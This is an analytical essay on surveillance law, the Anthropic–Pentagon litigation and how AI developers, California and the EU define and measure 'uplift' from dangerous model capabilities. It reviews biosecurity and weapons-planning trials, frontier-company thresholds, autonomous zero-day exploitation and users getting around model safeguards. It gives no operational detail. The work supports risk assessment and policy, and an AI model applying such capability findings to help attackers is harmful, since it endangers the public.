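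The government did not simply choose another vendor. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts under two different statutes, and the results so far conflict:

- On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, although the department remained free to choose its own AI vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).
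- On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's separate designation under the other statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

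Both lawsuits are about how the government may punish a supplier, so neither will resolve whether the Fourth Amendment limits an agency's use of AI to analyze a database it has bought. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that neither the Pentagon nor a company, however well intentioned, should write these rules. That seems right, but as long as Congress does not write them, the terms of supply contracts are among the few limits on agencies.

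### Can analysis be a search by itself?

American courts usually ask whether the police conducted a search when they obtained information. They have paid less attention to what the police do with it afterward, so an agency that obtained its data lawfully can generally argue that more sophisticated analysis of the data is not another search.

But two decisions show that a court can look beyond the moment when the government first obtains something. In *Riley*, the police lawfully held the suspect's phone but still needed a warrant to look through it. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit held that the police conducted a search when they accessed the aerial images. Neither decision quite covers purchased data, because the phone's owner in *Riley* had not shared its contents with a broker, and the Baltimore police had commissioned the flights themselves.

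Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson considers how the problem applies to camera footage in *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (2025). Video analytics is software that recognizes people, vehicles and other objects in footage. In a city with a thousand cameras, where most footage would otherwise go unwatched, an officer can use it to search for every appearance of a man with a red backpack in the past month. Ferguson argues that this ability raises Fourth Amendment questions that courts miss if they treat the system as just more cameras.

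His point exposes a gap in the camera cases. The judges in *Tuggle* considered 18 months of footage of one house, and in Norfolk, Judge Davis considered how much of a driver's movements the network could capture. Neither measure changes when a city installs better software on the same cameras. But software that could list every visitor to Tuggle's house, with dates, would reveal much more in practice than the recordings did when officers had to watch them.

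One objection to restricting AI analysis is that an officer may watch lawfully recorded footage for as long as he likes, so the software only saves him time. A restriction would also need a limit, because sorting a spreadsheet is analysis, and so is checking a license plate against a list of stolen cars, which hardly anyone thinks should need a warrant. Treating every query as a search would stop a great deal of harmless police work. But if courts treated no query as a search, an agency could buy data in harmless batches and combine them to learn what it would have needed a warrant to find out directly.

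### The German answer

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this question on February 16, 2023, in a case about police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. The laws let the police link their databases and analyze them automatically. Hesse was already doing so with hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir.

The judges held that automated analysis intrudes on the rights of everyone whose personal data it uses, even when the police already hold the data lawfully. The right is *informational self-determination*, a person's right to decide in principle how others disclose and use their personal data. One reason was that the police might be using the data for a different purpose from the one they collected it for. Another was that the analysis can produce new knowledge about a person that the separate records did not reveal, which adds to the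 intrusion caused by the original collection.

The court allowed the practice under conditions that depend on how serious the intrusion is, which varies with the kind and amount of data and with the method. A narrow search for links to a known suspect is less serious than an open-ended search for suspicious patterns, and the judges saw particular risks in self-learning systems. Police may use the most serious kinds of analysis only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. The two laws allowed far-reaching analysis to prevent crimes without requiring such a danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

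This approach avoids having to treat either every query as a search or none as one. A check against a list of stolen cars can count as a slight intrusion that needs little justification, while a profile assembled from every police file needs a lot. American judges would find the approach hard to copy, because under *Chatrie* surveillance either is a search or is not. Congress could adopt it by statute, but would then have to decide which data and methods are serious enough for the stricter rules, as the German court left the state legislatures to do. The German ruling was also about data held by police, so it would not have protected the people in the Hacker News experiment from a stalker who had $4 to spend.

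## How do AI developers and lawmakers define uplift?

A court can decide one case and leave the baseline vague for the next, but an AI developer that promises to add safeguards once a model gives people too much help has to define in advance how much is too much, and compared with what. Lawmakers who want to hold developers to such promises have to do the same. Developers' and lawmakers' definitions differ enough that the same test result could trigger safeguards at one company but not at another.

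### The marginal-risk framework

When Kapoor and colleagues proposed their method for assessing marginal risk in February 2024, researchers were arguing about whether it was safe to release model weights. One study would show that an open model gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and critics would reply that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought that people on each side were answering only part of the question. They set out six steps for assessing any particular kind of misuse:

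1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline includes defenses as well as tools. A spam filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes good phishing emails adds less risk than one would expect from the emails alone. A comparison of an open model with a closed one also has to account for how well the closed model's safeguards work, since users sometimes get around them.

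Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse they considered, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Four of the seven did not assess marginal risk, the fourth step. The biosecurity study also left out the existing risk, the ease of defense and the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society.

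They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let people with no editing skill produce them on a laptop, and users could adapt a model to depict a specific person.

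Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about security flaws depended on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026 the company had a model that could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone should therefore redo the analysis before applying it to a new open model. Astra does not show that the conclusion was wrong about the open models of 2024, because its own weights are not public.

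Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release one. They also acknowledge that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

Later writers have mostly accepted the method and complained that few people use it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeated the six steps and the finding that evidence was lacking. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools. They added that a comparison made at release can go out of date because others may retrain the model and weaken its safeguards, and they want developers to repeat the comparison when this happens.

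The idea reached lawmakers partly through Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead authors of the 2024 paper. He was also a lead writer of the California report that recommended centering policy on marginal risk, so the report's endorsement is not independent confirmation that the approach works. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Bommasani and his colleagues did not want lawmakers to wait until AI had caused measurable harm. They counted modeling, simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence, and they took no position on any particular bill.

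### What OpenAI counts as new

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it could open a qualitatively new route with "no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

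The detailed thresholds for the two levels only roughly follow the distinction between a cheaper capability and one that is new to the world. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it gives "novices" enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The capability is new to the novice, but experts already had it.

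In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. That is mostly a cheaper capability. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many well-protected systems without human intervention. Skilled people have found such flaws for decades, so the new capability is doing this at scale without their help.

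OpenAI also uses five criteria to decide which dangers to track. One is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved with existing tools (such as those available in 2021) at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. The criterion therefore covers some attacks that were already possible. If a model cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $1,000, the $1,000 attack is net new even though rich attackers could already carry it out. OpenAI doesn't specify how large the saving must be, whereas Bankston and Soltani proposed a tenfold rule for surveillance.

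The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, measurable threats that meet all five criteria. Threats that nobody can measure yet may be just as serious. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own method.

OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It still used the existing Critical threshold when it classified Astra on September 1.

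### Whom the other companies have in mind

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not say what the help is compared with, so read literally, the threshold might include a model that helps no more than a good textbook.

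The other threshold, which is much more specific, covers novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to develop and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In 2025, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for moderately resourced state programs, but the current weapons thresholds do not single out states.

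Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for a model's cyberattack abilities. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version said these abilities could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and a rewrite in February 2026 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

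Anterola and colleagues used Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. Under that framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has similar wording and concerns actors with low to medium resources.

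Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 distinguished new capabilities from improved ones most clearly. Meta rated a model Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. It rated a model High if the model gave significant uplift toward such a scenario without being enough to make it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's document partly inspired its list of criteria, including the requirement that a danger be net new.

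| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Give enough help to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Expert, or no human at all | None stated | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the production of a threat alone |
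| OpenAI, cyber, High | None stated | None stated | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | No human guiding the work | None stated | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out novel attacks |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Person or group with basic technical training | None stated | Help significantly |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023, as an example | Replace a world-leading specialist |
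| Google DeepMind, cyber | None stated | No generative AI | Add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, 2025, Critical | Varied with the scenario | Existing tools and resources | Make a catastrophic scenario possible that otherwise would not be |

### One result, several verdicts

Suppose a developer tests people with undergraduate biology degrees on the steps needed to make a known pathogen. With the tools of 2021, 5 in 100 succeed. With the best AI models of 2023, 18 succeed, and with the new model, 20 do.

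The model has quadrupled the success rate relative to OpenAI's baseline, which would be strong evidence that its capability is High. It has added two successes per hundred compared with the models of 2023. Anthropic mentions 2023 only in its threshold for novel weapons, so its staff would have to decide which comparison to make for these novices. If they used 2023 for both thresholds, they could reasonably conclude that the new model did not help significantly. Someone applying Meta's wording could argue that the model did not "uniquely enable" anything, since a few people succeeded without any AI.

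None of these companies would base a decision on a single test, and succeeding at an exercise is not the same as making a weapon. But the example shows that the choice of comparison year alone can reverse a conclusion. The conditions of 2021 also become harder to recreate as time passes. Testers must now keep the comparison group away from the AI answers built into search engines, and they cannot make participants forget what they have learned from chatbots since.

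In cybersecurity the disagreement goes beyond dates. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do and Google DeepMind looks at the harm that would follow. They estimate the harm from each type of attack as:

E[H] = N × P × h

Expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success would cause $20 million of expected harm. If a model doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the expected harm would be $60 million, of which the model would have added $40 million.

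They then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and can be higher if the weights are open. With a factor of 0.1 for vetted customers, the $40 million falls to $4 million. OpenAI would still rate the model High because its abilities have not changed, but whether it crossed Google DeepMind's threshold could depend on who had access.

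Anterola and colleagues want companies to convert their thresholds into this common unit, which would make the thresholds easier to compare and audit. But the numbers are still weak. The researchers describe their own cyber figures as illustrative and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold.

The baseline matters in another way in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it by helping to double the pace of AI progress, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic observed over an extended period before AI contributed much to the work. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it constant. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count, because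 the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement and a constant pace might simply continue.

### What California and the EU compare with

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An early draft applied a marginal-risk test directly to these harms. It covered abilities that could cause them in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a model the bill regulated.

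The final bill instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. The ordinary-person standard matters because such a person may be unable to find or recognize a method published in specialist journals. The bill covered only models above certain levels of computing power and cost, so a small AI model could have counted as a public source. If a small model already gave the same instructions, a developer might have argued that its large model was not responsible for the harm.

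California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, closed that gap. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

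The definition excludes risks from information that the public can get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a *foundation model*, the law's term for a broad class of general-purpose AI models. The comparison is therefore with a world that has libraries and search engines but no foundation models of any size. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not specify whose access matters, so the exclusion seems to cover a method in a public library even if a novice would never find it there.

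The requirement of a similar form may have some of the same effect. If the steps for making a toxin are spread over 40 papers and a model combines them into one set of instructions, those instructions were not public before, even though every fact in them was. In *Reporters Committee*, the Supreme Court treated a compiled rap sheet as different from the scattered records behind it. The law does not settle how this applies to SB 53, so a court could read "form" the same way or decide that the 40 papers are similar enough to the instructions.

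The exception also covers only information. A model that works out from a photograph why an experiment failed is giving advice that probably exists nowhere else, and a model that breaks into a power company's network is acting rather than giving information. A developer could not easily excuse either by arguing that the same information is available elsewhere.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. This risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The chapter describes the risk of large-scale cyberattacks in similar terms. A model can therefore pose these risks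 by helping novices do something new to them or by helping experts do more damage.

Both descriptions imply a comparison with an earlier, higher barrier, but neither gives a year or a set of tools to compare against. The code also has no counterpart to SB 53's exception for public information. Developers set their own levels of risk and explain them to the European Commission's AI Office, so much of the choice of baseline is left to them.

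California also leaves developers to define their own thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. A baseline that a company picked for its own purposes can therefore shape how it complies with the law.

### Marginal or absolute?

The main argument for using marginal risk is that it avoids blaming AI for information already available in a library. If a model repeats a paragraph from a microbiology textbook, blocking the answer inconveniences students and doctors and stops few attackers. Restricting the model but not the textbook would also treat one source more harshly than another for no good reason. Kapoor and colleagues add that examining the whole chain of events can show where a defense would work better. For instance, biological information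 may not be the main obstacle to an attack, so controls on later steps could do more good.

The alternative is an absolute threshold, a term people use for two different things. One is a threshold for capability, like OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which a model crosses by doing certain tasks, regardless of what other tools can do. The other is a threshold for risk, meaning the total chance and severity of harm that remains after safeguards.

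Absolute capability is much easier to check than marginal risk. Evaluators can give a model a set of systems to break into and see what happens, without recruiting a comparison group or arguing about what people could do in 2021, and outsiders can repeat the test. Marginal risk is hard to observe even afterward. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be 0.2% of the central figure, far too little to notice in the total. However, a model may exceed a threshold for absolute capability without giving attackers anything they lacked.

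The argument for considering absolute risk is that the existing level of risk matters too. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is one in a million and a model doubles it. That adds one chance in a million. If the chance was already one in a thousand, a model that increased it by only 10 percent would add a hundred times as much. A small marginal risk also doesn't show that the existing risk is tolerable, since one in a thousand might be more than a society should accept even if a model added nothing.

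A company also has an incentive to choose a baseline that makes its model look harmless, especially if that baseline can include [what rivals have released].

 

Anthropic now uses both approaches. For each threat, it promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain that argument publicly. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must approve the decision. Its recommendations for the industry use the marginal approach, calling for strong arguments that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally,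 though earlier versions of the policy presented some of them as unilateral commitments.

It makes sense to use both absolute and marginal tests. An absolute test of capability is a good way to decide which models need a closer look, because it is quick and doesn't depend on a disputed baseline. A marginal comparison can then show whether restricting the model would prevent much harm. But a developer that finds little marginal risk in a dangerous field should still tell the public how large the total risk has become.

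## What have trials with and without AI help measured?

After choosing a baseline, a company still has to measure how much its model adds. Researchers have tried this mostly in biology, where the results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict. In one, AI made no significant difference to how many novices finished the work in a laboratory, while in the other it more than tripled novices' accuracy in exercises on a computer. Participants in both studies used mostly the same models.

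### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor they are worried about, and randomly choose who gets the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more skilled ones might pick the model, and the researchers would mistake their skill for the model's help. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly, especially in large groups. Everyone then attempts the same task with the same time limit. Ideally, the graders do not know who had the model, and use a measure of success that the researchers chose beforehand.

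The control group works without the model, and the baseline is what its members are allowed to use. A trial has to measure what real people manage without the model, whereas the Supreme Court in *Knotts* could simply imagine a police car that had kept the suspect in sight.

Counting how many people finish a task by a deadline cannot show whether AI let them do something they couldn't do before or only helped them do it faster. To measure time saved, researchers also have to record when each person finishes.

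The first trials found little effect from AI help. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild gain over internet access alone, too small to distinguish from chance. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

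### 153 novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

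Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). U, the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed, was 0.79. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

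The results for individual tasks were more favorable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves less weight because it leaves out people who dropped out and is one of many comparisons. The AI group also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average. But the average counts people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the study, so the gap reflects a higher success rate as well as greater speed.

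Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI than in the group without it. The steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

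They also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold increase in the chance of success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is more tentative than the main one. The trial as a whole suggests a modest benefit, mostly in getting started and making progress.

### What nine successes can rule out

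Only nine people completed the core tasks, so three or four more successes in one group would have changed the main result considerably. With the control group's 6.6% success rate as the baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to a true success rate with AI of about 2% to 17%. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that these models made novices five times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out that they made them twice as likely.

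The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the control group's actual rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Low completion also makes it hard to show that a capability is new to the actor. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, so some novices could already do the work without AI if they had eight weeks and a good laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues would flag a possible novel capability if none of the 76 had succeeded, but even then the true success rate without AI could have been almost 4%.

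The trial also did not require participants to obtain a laboratory and materials, which staff supplied, or to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that any participant could have carried out the whole process independently, with or without AI.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, and the longest took up to 13 hours. There were two cohorts:

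- Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. They alternated between working with AI and working without it.
- Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer coding problems. Each typically did one problem, either with AI or without it.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but their figure seems to be a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

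Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, the experts 22.2% and the novices without AI 5.1%. The experts did better on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% to 25.3% for the novices with AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have scored higher with more time. The comparison is also weak evidence about laboratory work, where experts have practical skills that these tests do not measure.

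The models often did better alone than with a novice. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of novices who could use it. As Vaccaro and colleagues warned, some people may have only passed on the model's answers, and they probably made some of those answers worse.

AI did not help on one benchmark, a long virology design problem. People without AI scored 58.2%, and people with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. In the other exercises, the model may have helped most by finding such sources. The result is not conclusive, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer. But it illustrates how much the baseline matters, since giving everyone one document may have been enough to remove the gain.

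The study has weaknesses that a larger trial could fix. Most of the benchmarks depended on the same ten people, who alternated between conditions in a fixed rather than random order. A few participants found some of the questions online. The overall gain is too large for these problems to explain easily, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Why both results can be right

The most obvious explanation is that the tasks were different. A benchmark question only requires choosing an answer, but a novice in a laboratory also has to carry out the procedure by hand, notice when something goes wrong and start again. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Handling cells may be easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

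The laboratory trial and the benchmarks also measured success differently. The benchmarks counted each correct answer, while the trial's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks, so a person could get useful help with two of them and still count as a failure. Within the trial, the evidence of a benefit is also stronger for single steps than for the whole sequence.

The split between digital and physical work explains only part of the results. In the laboratory trial, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which is a manual skill. It was less useful for assembling DNA, where participants needed the models to analyze genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner but asked for the right ones about as often as the control group. Novices usually cannot tell a wrong sequence from a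 right one, so it was hard for participants to check the advice before they had spent several days acting on it.

Accordingly, between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping them less.

### Creating a plan and improving one

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an Amazon model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon. Most of the 527 participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a budget of $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. Most studies don't include a budget in the baseline.

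Participants worked in three groups. One wrote a plan with only the internet, and another wrote one with the model as well. The third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This allowed the researchers to measure two effects:

- *Generative uplift* is help with creating a plan from scratch. They measured it by comparing first-day plans written with and without the model.
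- *Revisionist uplift* is help with improving a plan that already exists. They measured it by comparing the third group's plans before and after revision.

Technical and security experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which plans had involved AI. The researchers counted the uplift as "material" only if at least one score rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for creating plans and for improving them.

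Only the radiological plans met this standard. In all four fields, however, experts judged that some of the model's instruction was as good as an experienced teacher's with a PhD. The share ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. The chemistry result illustrates the difference between absolute capability and uplift, because the model often taught as well as an expert, but the people it helped did not produce materially better plans than people with a search engine.

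The revision test is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. People often improve a draft when they return to it a day later, and this design counts that improvement as the model's effect. Requiring both effects to be present helps somewhat, since a second look could not raise the scores of first-day plans. But this requirement would miss a model that was very good at creating plans and no help in revising them. This could happen, because Gupta and colleagues found significant effects in opposite directions in at least one field.

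The scores are also experts' guesses about plans that, for ethical reasons, nobody could carry out. Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters before releasing it more widely, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The radiological result therefore does not describe the model that customers got.

### Strong on information, weak on the whole chain

Anterola and colleagues compare company thresholds and also review the evidence on biological weapons. They describe an uneven pattern that fits these results. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing and planning to avoiding detection. AI helps a great deal in the early stages, which depend mostly on information. Models score near the maximum on some written tests, so those tests can no longer measure improvement. Leading models still had room to improve on a test of practical virology knowledge,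 where they scored about 52% by April 2026, against about 22% for experts.

They find that the measured uplift across the whole chain of stages is low and does not rise steadily from one model to the next. An attack fails if any necessary stage fails, and several stages depend on materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so better information may change the outcome very little.

That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much AI helps across a complete chain. The closest evidence Anterola and colleagues have is from trials in which Anthropic compared protocols people wrote with and without its models. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 as a warning signal. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

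It published these ratios without confidence intervals, and the groups were small, so a reader cannot tell whether 1.97 is really higher than 1.82 or lower than 2. The finding of low uplift across the whole chain therefore depends partly on reasoning about which stages are hardest. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already weakening some physical barriers, so that reasoning could go out of date.

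### Trials in developers' system cards

AI developers publish their own test results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one human trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI had already run its test of GPT-4. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

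Anthropic has continued to run trials with newer models. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology protocol, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, about a catastrophic scenario, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

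Since then Anthropic has concentrated on expert teams. It already treats its leading models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but it is still unclear whether they can replace the rare specialists needed for novel ones. *The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes one exercise with Claude Mythos 5. Six biology PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work on a problem about a crop disease. Some specialized in plant diseases and the others were general microbiologists. All six teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped, but comparing the two groups could suggest whether it made up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

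Anthropic nonetheless concluded in the June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, which are versions of the same model, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came to the same conclusion about the threshold, because the model's errors limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts.

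Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November system card's results from the latest exercise, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams again had 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour working days, the model saved about 87% of the time. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

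In each of two scenarios, most of the 16 participants (13 in one and 14 in the other) said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders' estimate suggests that they could have finished without it in about three weeks, which would mean that the model sped up their work rather than giving them a new capability. But the estimate is a judgment about work that nobody did, and part of its rise from 8.4 days may be only because the newer model wrote longer or more elaborate reports.

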